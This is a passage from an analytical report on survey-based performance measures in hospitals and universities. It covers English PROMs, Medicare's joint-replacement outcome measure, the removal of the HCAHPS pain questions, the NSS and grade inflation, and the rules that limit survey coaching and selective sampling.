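Suppose the national average gain is 22.5, and Northside's patients on average do as Mrs. Ellis did. Northside's adjusted gain is then 23.5. Southside's patients also go from 17 to 39 on average, but they have fewer other illnesses, so the model predicted 40. Southside's adjusted gain is 21.5. Both hospitals have a raw gain of 22, but Northside's adjusted gain is 2 points higher because its patients were sicker.

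Whether a 2-point gap between hospitals is statistically significant depends on how many patients each has. If individual results scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 9 points, and 200 patients at each hospital completed both questionnaires, the gap is just significant by the usual standard. With 50 patients each, it could easily be due to chance.

Asking patients about their symptoms both before and after an operation can also correct for how they tend to describe them. Some people exaggerate their symptoms and others play them down. If this habit shifts both of a patient's scores by the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes its effect. This isn't possible with a satisfaction score taken only once, after discharge. But subtraction doesn't remove the effect of a feeling that appears only after the operation, so a grateful patient may still play down the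 pain that remains.

### The English program

England's National Health Service (NHS) made patient reported outcome measures compulsory for hospitals in April 2009. According to *Factors associated with non-response in routine use of patient reported outcome measures*, the program covered four planned operations: hip replacement, knee replacement, groin hernia repair and varicose vein surgery. Private hospitals had to take part when they treated NHS patients, but patients could refuse. *Clinicians’ and patients’ views of metrics of change* suggests that the results might improve care by helping patients choose better hospitals, clinicians and managers review their own work, and the bodies that buy and regulate care act on the figures. Black argued in *Patient reported outcome measures could help transform healthcare* that comparing providers in this way would stimulate improvement.

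The operations look very successful. NHS Digital's *Finalised Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs) in England*, covering April 2021 to March 2022, reports that 97 percent of hip replacement patients who responded had improved, by an average of 22.5 points on the Oxford Hip Score. For knee replacements, 95 percent had improved. The pandemic may have affected who responded that year. The report also doesn't compare these patients with similar ones who didn't have surgery. People tend to have operations when their pain is bad, so a few might have felt somewhat better anyway.

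The finding that 97 percent of patients improved is strong evidence for hip replacement, but it is little help in choosing a hospital. When almost all patients improve at almost every hospital, comparisons between hospitals have to use how much patients improved.

Over its first three years, to March 2012, the program and the publication of its results had little apparent effect on which patients hospitals selected for the four operations or on how well those patients did. The evidence is limited because the program produced the data, so there are no equivalent national scores from before it began, and because every hospital had to join, so there was no comparison group. These limits could have hidden a small benefit, but not a very large one. Some years later, *An alternative approach to implementing patient-reported outcome measures* still described growing uncertainty about the program's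 overall impact on quality.

One likely reason is that surgeons did not know how to use the scores. *Surgeon's experiences of receiving peer benchmarked feedback using patient-reported outcome measures* studied surgeons who had received their own patients' results alongside those of their peers. Using PROMs to judge performance was new to most of them, and some interpreted the scores by equating them with satisfaction surveys or with revision rates, the share of joints that need a repeat operation. A low score also doesn't identify its cause, which could be the surgery, the physiotherapy or operating on people who had little to gain, and the hospital receives the score more than half a year later.

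The NHS later offered hospitals a bonus for good hip and knee results if at least half of their patients completed the first questionnaire. The program has shrunk, and NHS Digital's *Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs) in England, Final 2024/25 data* covers only hip and knee replacements. It also describes difficulties processing the data on complex old computer systems.

### Medicare's hip and knee measure

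Medicare uses the same idea with a different measure. Quality Reporting Center's *July 2025 Public Reporting HSRs* (2025), a training session for hospitals, describes the method. Patients answer a short questionnaire about their hip or knee before surgery and again 300 to 425 days after it. Hip surgery counts as a success if the patient's score rises by at least 22 points out of 100, and knee surgery if it rises by at least 20. According to National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 3559*, the developers took these thresholds from published research on what patients regard as a substantial benefit and checked them with a group of patients.

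CMS then calculates

hospital's score = (predicted success rate ÷ expected success rate) × national success rate

The predicted rate is the model's estimate for this hospital, given its own results. The expected rate is what an average hospital would achieve with the same patients. If the predicted rate is 63 percent, the expected rate is 70 and the national rate is 69, the hospital scores about 62. The adjustment includes facts missing from billing records, such as back pain and how well the patient understands medical information.

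In the first voluntary round, hospitals' scores averaged 69 percent and ranged from 47 to 82, a far wider spread than a measure with a 97 percent success rate could show. But the range is a rough guide at best, because only 42 hospitals had even one eligible patient with complete answers from both dates, and hospitals that volunteer are unlikely to be typical.

Reporting became mandatory for operations from July 2024 to June 2025. The American Association of Hip and Knee Surgeons' *Health Policy Fellow Update* (2024) gave 30 September 2026 as the deadline for submitting those patients' follow-up answers. CMS plans to publish the first results in summer 2027. Hospitals with complete answers for fewer than half of their eligible patients will lose part of their payment increase in fiscal year 2028. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) puts the penalty for failing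 the reporting program's requirements at a quarter of the annual increase and lists no changes to the hip and knee measure.

For now, then, the penalty depends on whether a hospital collects answers, and a hospital whose patients report no improvement loses nothing. That will probably change in January 2028, when CMS starts a mandatory payment model for joint replacements called CJR-X. More than 2,200 hospitals will participate, according to National Law Review's *CJR-X Mandatory Bundled Payment Model*. Hospitals that spend less than a target can keep some of the savings, but only if they reach a minimum quality score. National Law Review's *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Finalize Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement* (2026) lists patient-reported outcomes among the measures used to calculate that score.

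### Missing patients

PROMs need two completed questionnaires from the same person, so a patient who skips either one doesn't count towards the response rate. Quality Reporting Center gives the example of a hospital with six eligible patients. Four complete the first questionnaire and four complete the second, which is 67 percent each time, but only three complete both, so the response rate is 50 percent. If completing one questionnaire is unrelated to completing the other, a hospital that gets 70 percent at each stage ends up with 49 percent and misses the requirement.

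The NHS pilots suggested that 75 to 90 percent of patients would return the second questionnaire. *Factors associated with non-response in routine use of patient reported outcome measures* reports that the rate in the national program ranged from 30 to 100 percent across providers. *Quality and safety in the independent healthcare sector 2025* (2025), from IHPN, the trade body for England's private hospitals, shows that only 60 of the 129 private hospitals with PROMs data had enough to calculate an adjusted gain.

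A low response rate can inflate a hospital's score. Suppose 80 of 100 patients gain 25 points and the other 20 gain only 10, for a true average of 22. If the 80 are satisfied and all reply, but only 5 of the other 20 do, the average comes out at 24.1. A hospital with the same results that got replies from every patient would score about 2 points lower, a difference as large as the one between Northside and Southside.

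Medicare tries to correct for nonresponse by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of patients who seldom respond, but this can't correct for differences in recovery between respondents and nonrespondents whose records look alike. The 50 percent rule is a useful minimum, but it still allows many patients' answers to be missing.

### Patients who cannot show a gain

Every questionnaire has a top score, and patients who start near it have little room to improve. Someone who scores 30 on the Oxford Hip Score before surgery can gain at most 18 points, less than the national average gain, even with a perfect new hip. The English method allows for this by predicting each patient's result from the starting score. Under Medicare's threshold, however, an individual hip patient who starts above 78 out of 100 can't count as a success. Patients already at the lowest score can get worse without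 their score changing.

The choice of questionnaire also changes the result. IHPN reports that about 90 percent of NHS patients who had a first hip replacement at a private hospital improved on the EQ-5D, and a higher share improved on the Oxford score. The EQ-5D has five questions on general health, including one on anxiety and depression, so a patient with a good new hip and a bad back may show no improvement on it.

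AAHKS warns that Medicare's measure could reduce access to care, because surgeons may hesitate to operate on patients who might not reach the threshold. Sometimes they would be right, since a patient with a fairly healthy hip has less to gain from major surgery. But hesitating would harm patients who would gain, say, 15 points and be glad of them, yet miss the threshold. The early NHS figures show little sign that hospitals changed which patients they selected. This is mildly reassuring, but the figures predate the bonus, and CJR-X will put more money at stake.

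Six of the ten hospitals in England with the best EQ-5D results for hip replacement are private, although private hospitals make up under 40 percent of the hospitals with figures. They may be better at the operation, or their patients may be healthier in ways that the adjustment misses, and it isn't possible to tell which from a league table.

Patients cannot feel the benefit of much medical care. Treatment for high blood pressure prevents strokes, but patients can't tell whether they would otherwise have had one. Even groin hernia repair, one of the first four operations for which the NHS surveyed patients about their health, is partly a precaution against a dangerous complication, so a patient with few symptoms may report no benefit from a worthwhile operation. Emergency patients have no earlier score for comparison, because nobody surveyed them before they fell ill. They account for 40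 percent of NHS hospital admissions, according to *Feasibility of collecting and assessing patient-reported outcomes for emergency admissions*.

Medicare's measure also leaves out patients who die within 300 days of surgery, since they can't answer the follow-up questions. Complications that patients survive do affect their answers, and according to a National Quality Forum memo (2020), hospitals with more of these complications are expected to report less improvement. But only about 3.6 percent of Medicare's hip and knee patients have a serious complication. Even if a hospital had twice that rate, and every extra patient harmed missed the threshold as a result, its success rate would fall by less than 4 percentage points.

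## What happened when suspect survey questions were removed?

The simplest remedy for a survey question suspected of doing harm is to stop asking it. CMS did this with the HCAHPS questions on pain, after doctors' groups complained that the questions encouraged opioid prescribing. England dropped the overall satisfaction question from the National Student Survey (NSS) after the government claimed that the survey was lowering academic standards.

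### Pain scores and opioids

HCAHPS originally included three questions about pain. One asked patients how often their pain was "well controlled", and another asked how often staff did "everything they could" to help with it. Both questions asked about patients' experiences, but a hospital could, in principle, raise its score by giving out more painkillers.

In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, set standards for pain management because so many patients were undertreated. According to *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship*, the standards rested partly on mistaken ideas about how addictive opioids are, and they led hospitals to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign" alongside others such as blood pressure and heart rate. When Medicare later began tying payments to HCAHPS, hospitals also had a financial reason to want good pain scores.

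As the opioid epidemic grew, members of Congress and groups such as the American College of Emergency Physicians urged CMS to drop the questions, according to the U.S. Pain Foundation, an advocacy group for patients with pain. The American Society of Anesthesiologists was concerned that even publishing the scores might contribute to opioid use (*CMS removes pain management questions from HCAHPS survey*, 2016). The American Hospital Association (2016) proposed a narrower fix, in which CMS would suspend the use of the questions in the payment formula, keep asking them and publishing the results, and eventually tie payment to performance on redesigned questions.

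The federal health department acknowledged that many clinicians reported feeling pressure to overprescribe, but it described the connection between the questions and payment as "very limited", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS proposes eliminating pain management from HCAHPS payment score*. In November 2016, CMS (2016) stated that there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect". It took pain out of the payment formula anyway, to remove any financial pressure that clinicians might feel. CMS removed the questions in three steps:

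1. From fiscal year 2018, CMS stopped counting pain scores toward payment but continued to publish them, as the AAMC, the association of American medical schools, reported.
2. For patients discharged from January 2018, CMS replaced the old questions. The new ones asked whether patients had any pain, and how often staff talked with them about how much pain they had and how to treat it.
3. For patients discharged from October 2019, CMS deleted the new questions as well.

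A hospital could do well on the 2018 questions by discussing pain with patients every day, whatever it prescribed. Some critics still feared that staff would prescribe more opioids to raise the score. Within months of the first surveys, CMS proposed deleting the questions starting in January 2022, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic*. A presidential commission on the opioid crisis had recommended removing pain questions, and Congress required it in the SUPPORT Act of 2018. CMS moved the deletion up to October 2019, and its *National Implementation of the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems* (2018) lists both the commission and the act among the reasons.

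In its 2018 final rule, *Medicare Program*, CMS also announced that it would never publish the answers it had already collected. Hospitals could see their own results in preview reports until July 2020, according to the November 2019 issue of *CAHPS Insider*, a newsletter from the survey firm NRC Health. Patients had answered the new questions for 21 months. They completed about 3 million surveys a year, so the public never saw the pain answers from roughly 5 million surveys. In its 2019 training, CMS strongly advised hospitals not to add their own pain questions to the survey.

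### Did more opioids bring better scores?

In 2017, after CMS had announced the first step, *JAMA* published a test of the critics' theory. Jay Lee and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined insurance claims for more than 31,000 patients who had surgery at 47 Michigan hospitals between 2012 and 2014, according to HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores*. For each hospital, they compared the average amount of opioids patients obtained in the 30 days after discharge, converted to an equivalent dose of morphine, with the percentage of the hospital's HCAHPS respondents who said their pain was always well controlled.

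According to the journal AJMC, patients at the nine hospitals that prescribed the least opioid medication received less than 356 units on average, or about 47 tablets of 5-milligram oxycodone. Patients at the nine that prescribed the most received more than 465 units, or about 62 tablets. The average pain scores were 69.5 percent in the first group and 69.1 percent in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues still found no link between prescribing and pain scores after adjusting for patients' illnesses and earlier long-term opioid use.

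This is fairly good evidence that a Michigan hospital could send patients home with fewer pills without hurting its score. But doctors could still have felt pressure to prescribe. A surgeon may prescribe generously in the mistaken belief that this protects the hospital's score, and the comparison would not detect that pressure.

Pressure from the survey could also leave no visible link between prescribing and scores if struggling hospitals respond to it most. In an invented example, Eastside hospital has a pain score of 66, so its doctors increase the usual prescription from 45 tablets to 60, and the score rises to 69. Westside hospital already scores 69 with 45 tablets and changes nothing. A researcher comparing them afterward would see equal scores and conclude that the extra tablets made no difference, even though the survey led Eastside to prescribe more and the tablets raised its score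 by 3 points.

Lee and colleagues measured opioids that patients obtained after going home, whereas HCAHPS asked about pain during the stay. A hospital trying to raise its score would be more likely to give extra doses on the ward, which the researchers did not count. The sample was also small. If the true correlation between prescribing and scores were 0.25, a study of 47 hospitals would fail to detect it about six times in ten.

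Before-and-after studies avoid some of these problems because they follow the same institution as its prescribing changes. In *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy Do Not Change Patient*, surgeons at one institution reduced the average opioid prescription after keyhole hip surgery by 56.5 percent, from the equivalent of 33 oxycodone tablets to between 14 and 15. Patients rated their pain control 4.78 out of 5 on average before the change and 4.76 after. Only 25 patients gave ratings after the change, so the study could have missed a drop of about 0.2 points.

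The evidence from emergency departments is similar but limited. The review *Evaluation of Interventions to Reduce Opioid Prescribing for Patients Discharged* found four studies that reported patients' satisfaction with their opioid prescriptions. Two found no effect, one found a rise in satisfaction from 52 to 61 percent, and in the fourth only 1.9 percent of patients answered the survey. None of the studies in the review reported how much pain relief patients got.

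These studies evaluate programs to cut prescribing, so they don't show whether removing the HCAHPS questions also cut it. That is hard to establish because CMS removed the questions at every hospital at once, when prescribing was already falling. *Assessment of Opioid Prescribing Practices Before and After Implementation*, an evaluation of a program that one health system began in October 2016, had to allow for a modest national decline already under way. Many organizations were also educating and monitoring their own staff. *Reducing Opioid Overprescribing by Educating, Monitoring and Collaborating with Clinicians* describes one with about 120,000 patients a year, where prescriptions for the most tightly controlled opioids fell 19.6 percent below their earlier average. Its task force started collecting data in August 2016, before CMS had finalized the change to payment. If prescribing fell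 nationally after 2018, removing the questions may or may not have contributed.

### Overall satisfaction and grade inflation

The NSS used to ask every student how far they agreed that "Overall, I am satisfied with the quality of the course." The UK government argued in 2020 that universities could earn good scores by "dumbing down and spoon-feeding students", and that the survey gave academics a reason to mark generously. The share of graduates in England with a first, the highest class of degree, did rise from 16 percent in 2010–11 to 30 percent in 2018–19, according to the Office for Students' *NSS review* (2021).

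The Office for Students looked for a connection between the National Student Survey (NSS) and grade inflation in three ways, described in its *National Student Survey Grade inflation analysis* (2021). It first looked at timing. Universities were already awarding more firsts each year before the NSS started in 2005, and the trend did not change visibly in the years just after. It sped up in 2010–11, which colleagues of the regulator's analysts often pointed out was around the time the government raised the limit on tuition fees and encouraged universities to compete. But the survey could still have contributed if competition made universities care more about their NSS results.

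Over the same period, the share of students who found their course intellectually stimulating barely changed. The regulator treats this as a small piece of evidence that courses had not become easier. The evidence is weak because most students take only one degree and can't know whether it was harder ten years earlier.

The regulator then compared individual students, using the 2012 and 2019 surveys. Its model predicts whether a student was satisfied from their degree class, university, subject, entry qualifications, age and several other characteristics. The odds of being satisfied were about 1.5 times as high for students with a first as for similar students with an upper second, the next class down. If 86 percent of students with an upper second were satisfied, the model would predict about 90 percent for those with a first and 80 percent for those with lower honours.

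Almost all students answer the NSS before they receive their final result, so the result can't explain the gap. Generous marks earlier in the course or students' interest in the subject might explain it. Greenwald and Gillmore disagreed with Marsh and Roche over the same ambiguity, and the regulator's model can't resolve it either.

Finally, the regulator checked whether universities that increased their share of firsts the most between 2012 and 2019 also gained the most in satisfaction, and found almost no relationship. The correlation between the two changes was 0.03 (p = 0.77). The correlation between the change in firsts and the change in intellectual stimulation was 0.13, also not statistically significant. Judging by the p-values, the comparison covered about 120 universities, enough to make a true correlation much above 0.2 unlikely.

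So awarding more firsts was not an easy way to raise a score. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one between Michigan hospitals. Nearly every university awarded more firsts, and if the NSS had led them all to mark more generously to a similar degree, comparing them would not show that effect. The regulator rightly concluded only that the data gave no evidence that the NSS caused grade inflation, but did not definitively rule it out.

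In the review, academics critical of the NSS said that colleagues were trading better grades for favorable scores, which university leaders and students strongly disputed. Lecturers couldn't enforce such a trade with an individual student, because universities can't see how each student answered, but they could mark a whole class generously in the hope of better scores.

Other accounts described more ordinary pressure. One academic had to make changes and defend a course because of tiny movements in its percentages. The academics' union said universities chased "quick wins" such as returning marked work faster, which adds to staff workloads, though students may well benefit. Among managers and administrators who responded, 56 percent thought the NSS useful for holding universities to account, compared with 29 percent of academics. The responses show that the pressure existed in places, and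 the national correlations don't contradict this. Because respondents chose to take part, the responses can't show how common it was.

### After the question was dropped

The accusation of grade inflation prompted the review, but the regulator gave other reasons for changing the summary question. Critics thought that asking about "satisfaction" treated students too much like consumers, and people called the whole NSS a satisfaction survey although only one of its 27 questions asked about overall satisfaction. The regulator recommended a summary question or combined score that didn't use the word. England had no summary question from 2023, while the other three UK nations kept the old one.

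Dropping the question probably did little to reduce the pressure on universities to please their students. The TEF's chair told the review that the TEF had never used the question. The Guardian's league table gave it a weight of 5 percent, compared with 20 percent for NSS scores on teaching and feedback.

NSS scores have since continued to rise. In 2026, students across the UK were more positive than in 2025 on every theme of the survey. The Office for Students reports that in England, the share who responded positively about how universities listen to students rose from 77.6 to 80.2 percent. These gains came three years after England dropped the summary question, so they are weak evidence about the effect of removing it, and either better or easier courses could have produced them. The other nations could serve as a comparison group, since their students answer many of the same questions.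 If dropping the summary question mattered, grades and scores in England should have moved differently from those in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland after 2023. But fees and regulation also differ between the nations, and the effect of such a small change in incentives would be hard to detect.

### Was caution worth the lost information?

In both cases, an institution removed a question after complaints, which the data did not confirm. The removals may still have been reasonable. CMS had a good case for its first step, taking pain scores out of the payment formula, because opioid addiction can kill, many clinicians reported feeling pressure, and waiting for proof could have meant years of overprescribing. This step removed the financial incentive, and the public lost no information because CMS kept asking the questions and publishing the answers.

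The later steps are harder to defend. When CMS replaced the original questions, it lost its national record of how often patients' pain was well controlled, and when it deleted the new ones, it lost the record of whether staff even talked about pain. In return, it removed any pressure that remained after payment stopped depending on the scores, and some may well have remained, since hospitals care about their published results. CMS also worried that managers were using the survey to judge prescribing in emergency departments, whose patients it was never meant to cover. But CMS could have kept the answers confidential to remove the pressure from publication, and withheld hospital-level results to prevent misuse, while still tracking pain nationally.

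CMS lost this information at a bad time, because when hospitals cut opioid prescriptions, someone needs to check whether more patients are left in pain. The agency still called pain management a critical part of routine care, but it could no longer tell from its main patient survey whether pain management was getting worse.

England lost less information by dropping the overall satisfaction question from the National Student Survey (NSS), because answers to it closely followed answers to the rest of the survey. Universities and applicants can still get most of the same information from the remaining questions. But the regulator had relied on the overall question to test the government's charge about grade inflation, and it can't repeat that test in England for the years since 2023.

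CMS could have acted cautiously in 2016 and still learned whether the critics were right. It had already randomly assigned patients to different survey methods to measure each method's effect. It could also have first removed the pain questions from the payment formula at a random half of hospitals, then compared prescribing between the two groups a year later. A real objection is that, if the critics were right, patients at the other hospitals would have faced another year of overprescribing. But CMS would have had evidence when it decided whether to delete the questions altogether.

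## Can survey rules prevent coaching and selective sampling?

Deleting a question removes one target, but staff can still influence who answers the remaining questions and how they answer. Suppose a firm has 100 customers and 70 of them are happy. If all 100 answer its survey, it scores 70 percent. If it skips 20 of the 30 unhappy customers, it scores 70 out of 80, or 87.5 percent. To reach that score while surveying everyone, it would have to win over more than half of its unhappy customers.

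The same distortion can occur without cheating. If the firm surveys everyone but happy customers are three times as likely to reply as unhappy ones, the score is again 87.5 percent. Survey rules therefore have to address customers who don't reply as well as those who never receive a survey.

### The rules for American hospitals

Each month, a hospital or its survey firm draws a random sample of eligible discharges for HCAHPS. Every eligible patient must have a chance of selection, so the hospital can't leave out patients who complained. CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026) sets a minimum of 300 completed surveys a year, enough for a reliability of at least 0.80, and advises hospitals to aim for 335. If 17 percent of discharged patients are ineligible and 26 percent of the rest reply, about 21.6 percent of discharges produce a completed survey, so a hospital aiming for 335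 has to sample about 1,551 discharges a year.

A hospital that gets 300 replies early must still make every scheduled attempt to reach every patient in the sample. Otherwise it could stop after the early replies, which tend to be more positive. It also needs CMS's approval to sample some wards more heavily than others, and must supply the information needed to weight the answers. This way it can't improve its score by surveying mostly patients from a popular maternity ward.

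The sample excludes some patients, including those who go on to a nursing home or hospice and those who ask for "no publicity". A hospital could try to exclude unhappy patients by assigning them to these categories. If the hospital itself removes patients from the list, it must report how many it removed for each reason, so a large number of exclusions would at least be visible.

Eighteen approved survey firms handle 99.98 percent of surveys, and a few hospitals run their own. Using an outside firm keeps hospital staff from filling in blank forms or discarding negative ones. CMS also forbids sharing respondents' identities with the staff who care for them, which protects patients who criticize a nurse they may meet again. But hospitals choose and pay the firm, so it has a reason to keep them happy. CMS can withdraw approval from a firm that breaks the rules. CMS's *Addendum to the HCAHPS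 Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2026) also requires firms that survey by web to send test emails to their own project staff at least once a quarter, and to include CMS's team on request. These tests can reveal whether the survey goes out correctly.

Fixed timing stops hospitals from surveying patients when they are likely to give high scores, such as at the bedside on the last morning. Contact can't begin until 48 hours after discharge, and collection ends 49 days after the first attempt. Interviewers must also follow a fixed script, which stops them from steering the answers. In the phone script for the previous version of the rules, CMS allowed no change to the order of the questions or answer choices. Hospitals may add up to 12 questions of their own, but only at the end, so they can't open with a question that prompts praise.

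The most detailed rules cover what staff may say, hand out or wear. CMS's *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024) bans buttons marked "Always" or "10", any hint that the hospital hopes for a particular answer, and any reward for taking part. Staff may tell patients that a survey might arrive and encourage them to complete it, but must not show it to them. CMS's *HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0 Summary of Changes* (2024) lists no major changes to these rules in the final version.

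CMS also bans phrases that echo the survey. A nurse may ask "Are the nurses answering your questions?" but not "Did the nurses always answer your questions?", because the second question includes the survey's top answer, "always". Hospitals may not post "Let us know if we are not listening carefully to you", even though a worried patient might find that notice useful. Staff can still ask patients how to improve their stay and fix the problems they complain about.

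CMS enforces these rules by visiting survey firms and hospitals that run their own surveys, reviewing their materials, and checking each quarter's data for oddities such as unusually high response rates or many missing answers. A hospital that breaks the rules has to correct the problem, and CMS may attach a footnote to its published scores. If the problem persists, the hospital can lose part of its annual payment increase. Hospitals in Medicare's main payment system can't withhold a bad result unless they leave the reporting program.

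These checks are better suited to catching a careless survey firm than a nurse who tells patients she is hoping for a 10, since her remark leaves no trace in the records. Outsiders also can't easily judge how often hospitals or survey firms break the rules, because CMS keeps its feedback from visits confidential.

CMS calls it inappropriate to use HCAHPS to assess individual staff, partly because the questions are about nurses and doctors in general. Using the survey that way would also make coaching more tempting. A nurse whose own pay doesn't depend on the survey has less reason to plead for a 10 than a car salesperson with a bonus at stake.

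### Coaching in the National Student Survey

Unlike patients, who gain little if their hospital scores well, students may believe that a good NSS result makes their degrees more valuable. In 2008, an audio recording revealed staff at Kingston University urging psychology students to answer the NSS favorably because employers would think little of their degrees if the university did badly. The funding council responsible for the survey removed the department's results for that year.

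The current rules cover this case exactly. Ipsos, the research firm that conducts the NSS, tells staff not to link the survey to league tables, the TEF, job prospects or the value of a degree. Staff also may not explain the questions or the answer scale, sit beside students as they answer, or make them attend a session to complete it.

The Office for Students defines inappropriate influence as anything that may encourage students to give answers other than their true opinion. It judges a remark by how students perceive it, regardless of what the lecturer intended. Some of its rules are looser than the CMS rules for hospitals, which ban all incentives. Universities may hold voluntary completion sessions, and they may offer prize draws if these don't bias the answers.

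Enforcement depends largely on complaints, and the regulator rarely considers anonymous ones. When it finds a clear breach and enough evidence, it normally asks the university to investigate itself, under a senior person independent of the accused, and to report within 20 working days. If there is a conflict of interest, it can commission an outside investigation. Before acting, the regulator must decide that inappropriate influence took place and could have materially affected the results.

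This procedure suits a case like Kingston's, where there was a recording as evidence. It is weaker when students accept the argument that high scores help them, because they have no reason to complain. The 30 claims that the survey's previous coordinator investigated over seven years are therefore weak evidence of how common coaching was.

The regulator can suppress the affected course's results for the year, according to Student Voice AI, a company that analyzes student feedback. This penalizes a course that was likely to score well, but staff who expect a very low score might prefer to have none, despite the embarrassment of suppression. Suppression also discards the answers of students who ignored the coaching.

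### The 50 percent threshold

The regulator also suppresses results when fewer than 50 percent of students respond, as Student Voice AI (2026) reports. This protects readers from results based on a small and possibly unrepresentative minority. But it also lets students who refuse to take part keep everyone else's answers from being published. In 2017, student unions organized an NSS boycott because the government planned to use the survey in the TEF and link the TEF to higher tuition fees. Twelve universities and colleges fell below 50 percent and had no published results.

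At a university with the 2026 average response rate of 71.8 percent, a boycott does this if just over three in ten of the students who would otherwise have answered stay away. The 2017 boycott protested how the government used the survey, and no rule against coaching could have prevented it.

The threshold may tempt universities too. The Office for Students requires universities in Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland to promote the survey, but makes this optional in England. An English university that expects bad results could choose not to promote the survey and hope for a low response. This might not work, because Ipsos still contacts the students. A university that misses the threshold also risks losing its TEF rating for student experience.

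HCAHPS could not adopt the same threshold. In CMS's 2021 trial of survey methods, response rates at the 46 hospitals ranged from 14 to 40 percent, so all would have failed. CMS instead relies on the number of completed surveys and warns readers when a hospital has fewer than 100, which guards against chance variation but not bias.

### Who supplies the addresses?

Car makers' weaker controls did not stop dealers from asking for perfect scores. Ensing recommended that manufacturers verify customers' contact details, which suggests that many did not.

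The wrong-address trick the Nevada dealer described is hard to detect because a dealership needs so few wrong addresses. Suppose 90 of its 100 buyers are satisfied and its target is 95 percent. If it gives wrong addresses for six unhappy buyers and everyone else replies, its score rises to 90 out of 94, or nearly 96 percent. Six undeliverable questionnaires in 100 would probably not alarm anyone, and a check on the overall response rate would miss them. Phoning customers would catch them, provided the manufacturer had phone numbers that did not come from the dealer.

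American hospitals have a similar opportunity to sample selectively, because they supply the list of discharged patients and their contact details. CMS forbids survey firms to look elsewhere for missing email addresses. In the 2021 trial, the share of patients with an email address on file ranged from 11 percent at one hospital to 94 percent at another. Among patients assigned to a web survey with phone follow-up, 36.9 percent of those with an email address responded, compared with 18.6 percent of those without.

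A hospital could therefore make unhappy patients much less likely to answer by dropping their email addresses. Random sampling can't prevent this, because the patients would still be in the sample. It would be harder to do if staff record the addresses at admission, before anyone knows who will be unhappy.

### People who don't answer

Most nonresponse has nothing to do with cheating, and better survey methods can reduce it. Elliott, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients*, report the results of the 2021 trial. They sampled 36,001 patients and randomly assigned them, within each hospital, to one of six ways of receiving the survey:

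| Method | Response rate |
|---|---|
| Phone only | 22.1% |
| Mail only | 24.3% |
| Web, then phone | 30.3% |
| Web, then mail | 30.6% |
| Mail, then phone | 31.1% |
| Web, then mail, then phone | 36.5% |

The three-stage method also reached more of the patients surveys usually miss. Compared with mail alone, it brought in 32 percent more completed surveys from White patients, 75 percent more from Black patients and 90 percent more from Hispanic patients. Allowing 49 days for replies instead of 42 raised response rates by about 3 percentage points. Members of racial and ethnic minorities made up 51 percent of those who answered in the extra week and 40 percent of earlier respondents. CMS adopted the longer period in 2025.

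This is strong evidence about who answers, but it doesn't show that the scores are more accurate, since even with the best method, nearly two-thirds of patients didn't respond.

CMS also lets hospitals choose their survey method, and few have chosen the best one. In the second quarter of 2025, only 52 of 4,442 hospitals used web, mail and phone, while 1,945 still used mail alone. Another 1,887 used web followed by mail, which in the trial produced only 13 percent more surveys from Black patients than mail alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The mode adjustment corrects for the method's average effect on scores, but it can't recover answers from patients the method didn't reach.

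A low response rate alone is not a sign of manipulation. Saunders, Elliott and colleagues (2015), in *Do Differential Response Rates to Patient Surveys Between Organizations Lead to Unfair Performance Comparisons?*, studied the 2010 survey of cancer patients in England. A single firm mailed the questionnaire to every eligible patient at 158 hospitals, so hospitals had little control over who received it. Two-thirds of patients replied, but the rate ranged from 38.9 to 77.4 percent across hospitals. Chance explained 32 percent of this variation, and differences between the hospitals' patients explained another 58 percent. If every hospital had treated the same mix of patients, response rates would have ranged only from about 59 to 75 percent.

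A 50 percent threshold would therefore have removed some hospitals' results largely because their patients were younger or lived in poorer areas, and the published figures would have left out those patients' experiences.

Hospitals with higher response rates also tended to get better scores, and for many questions this remained true after adjusting for differences between their patients. Saunders and colleagues think good administration is a more likely explanation than hospitals finding ways to get replies from satisfied patients, since a well-run hospital keeps accurate addresses, which raises its response rate, and also gives patients a better experience. The link was generally strongest for questions about administration, which fits their explanation.

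They also predicted how the missing patients would have answered. With these predictions included, average scores fell by 2.4 percent, and the ranking of hospitals barely changed. Scores tended to fall most at hospitals with low response rates, so nonresponse had made the gaps between hospitals look slightly smaller than they were. The predictions would be too favorable if bad care itself discourages patients from replying. Still, the results are reassuring for a survey in which two-thirds of patients replied and an outside firm did the mailing, though less so for HCAHPS, where only about a quarter reply.

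### Honest answers to the wrong incentives

Suppose a lecturer drops the hardest third of her course and tells her 100 students which topics will be in the exam. The number of satisfied students rises from 70 to 85. Every student receives the survey and answers it in private, and nobody has hinted at what to write. The score of 85 percent accurately records the students' opinions, but they have learned less.

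No survey rule forbids this, because the rules protect the sample, the wording and the students' freedom to give their true opinion. Survey rules also don't forbid a doctor from ordering an unnecessary scan to reassure a patient. CMS urges hospitals to focus on overall quality of care rather than on the survey's measures, but it can't tell from patients' answers which hospitals have done so.

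## Does combining satisfaction with outcomes help?

If a lecturer drops the hardest third of her course, no survey rule can detect it, but a second measure, such as her students' results in the next course, might. Regulators often add a second measure through a composite score, a single rating that combines several weighted measures.

### Sums, minimums and separate ratings

Combining measures can make a rating more accurate because their errors partly cancel out. Suppose student ratings correlate with teaching quality at 0.45, the figure from the studies of common exams. If a second measure has the same correlation with quality but makes unrelated errors, the average of the two correlates with quality at 0.58. If the two measures instead correlate with each other at 0.95, their average correlates with quality at only 0.46.

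The weak point of a weighted sum is that a high score on one measure makes up for a low score on another. Take two invented hospitals, scored out of 100, where satisfaction and outcomes count equally and an average of 60 earns a bonus:

| | Satisfaction | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| Lakeside | 62 | 62 | 62 |

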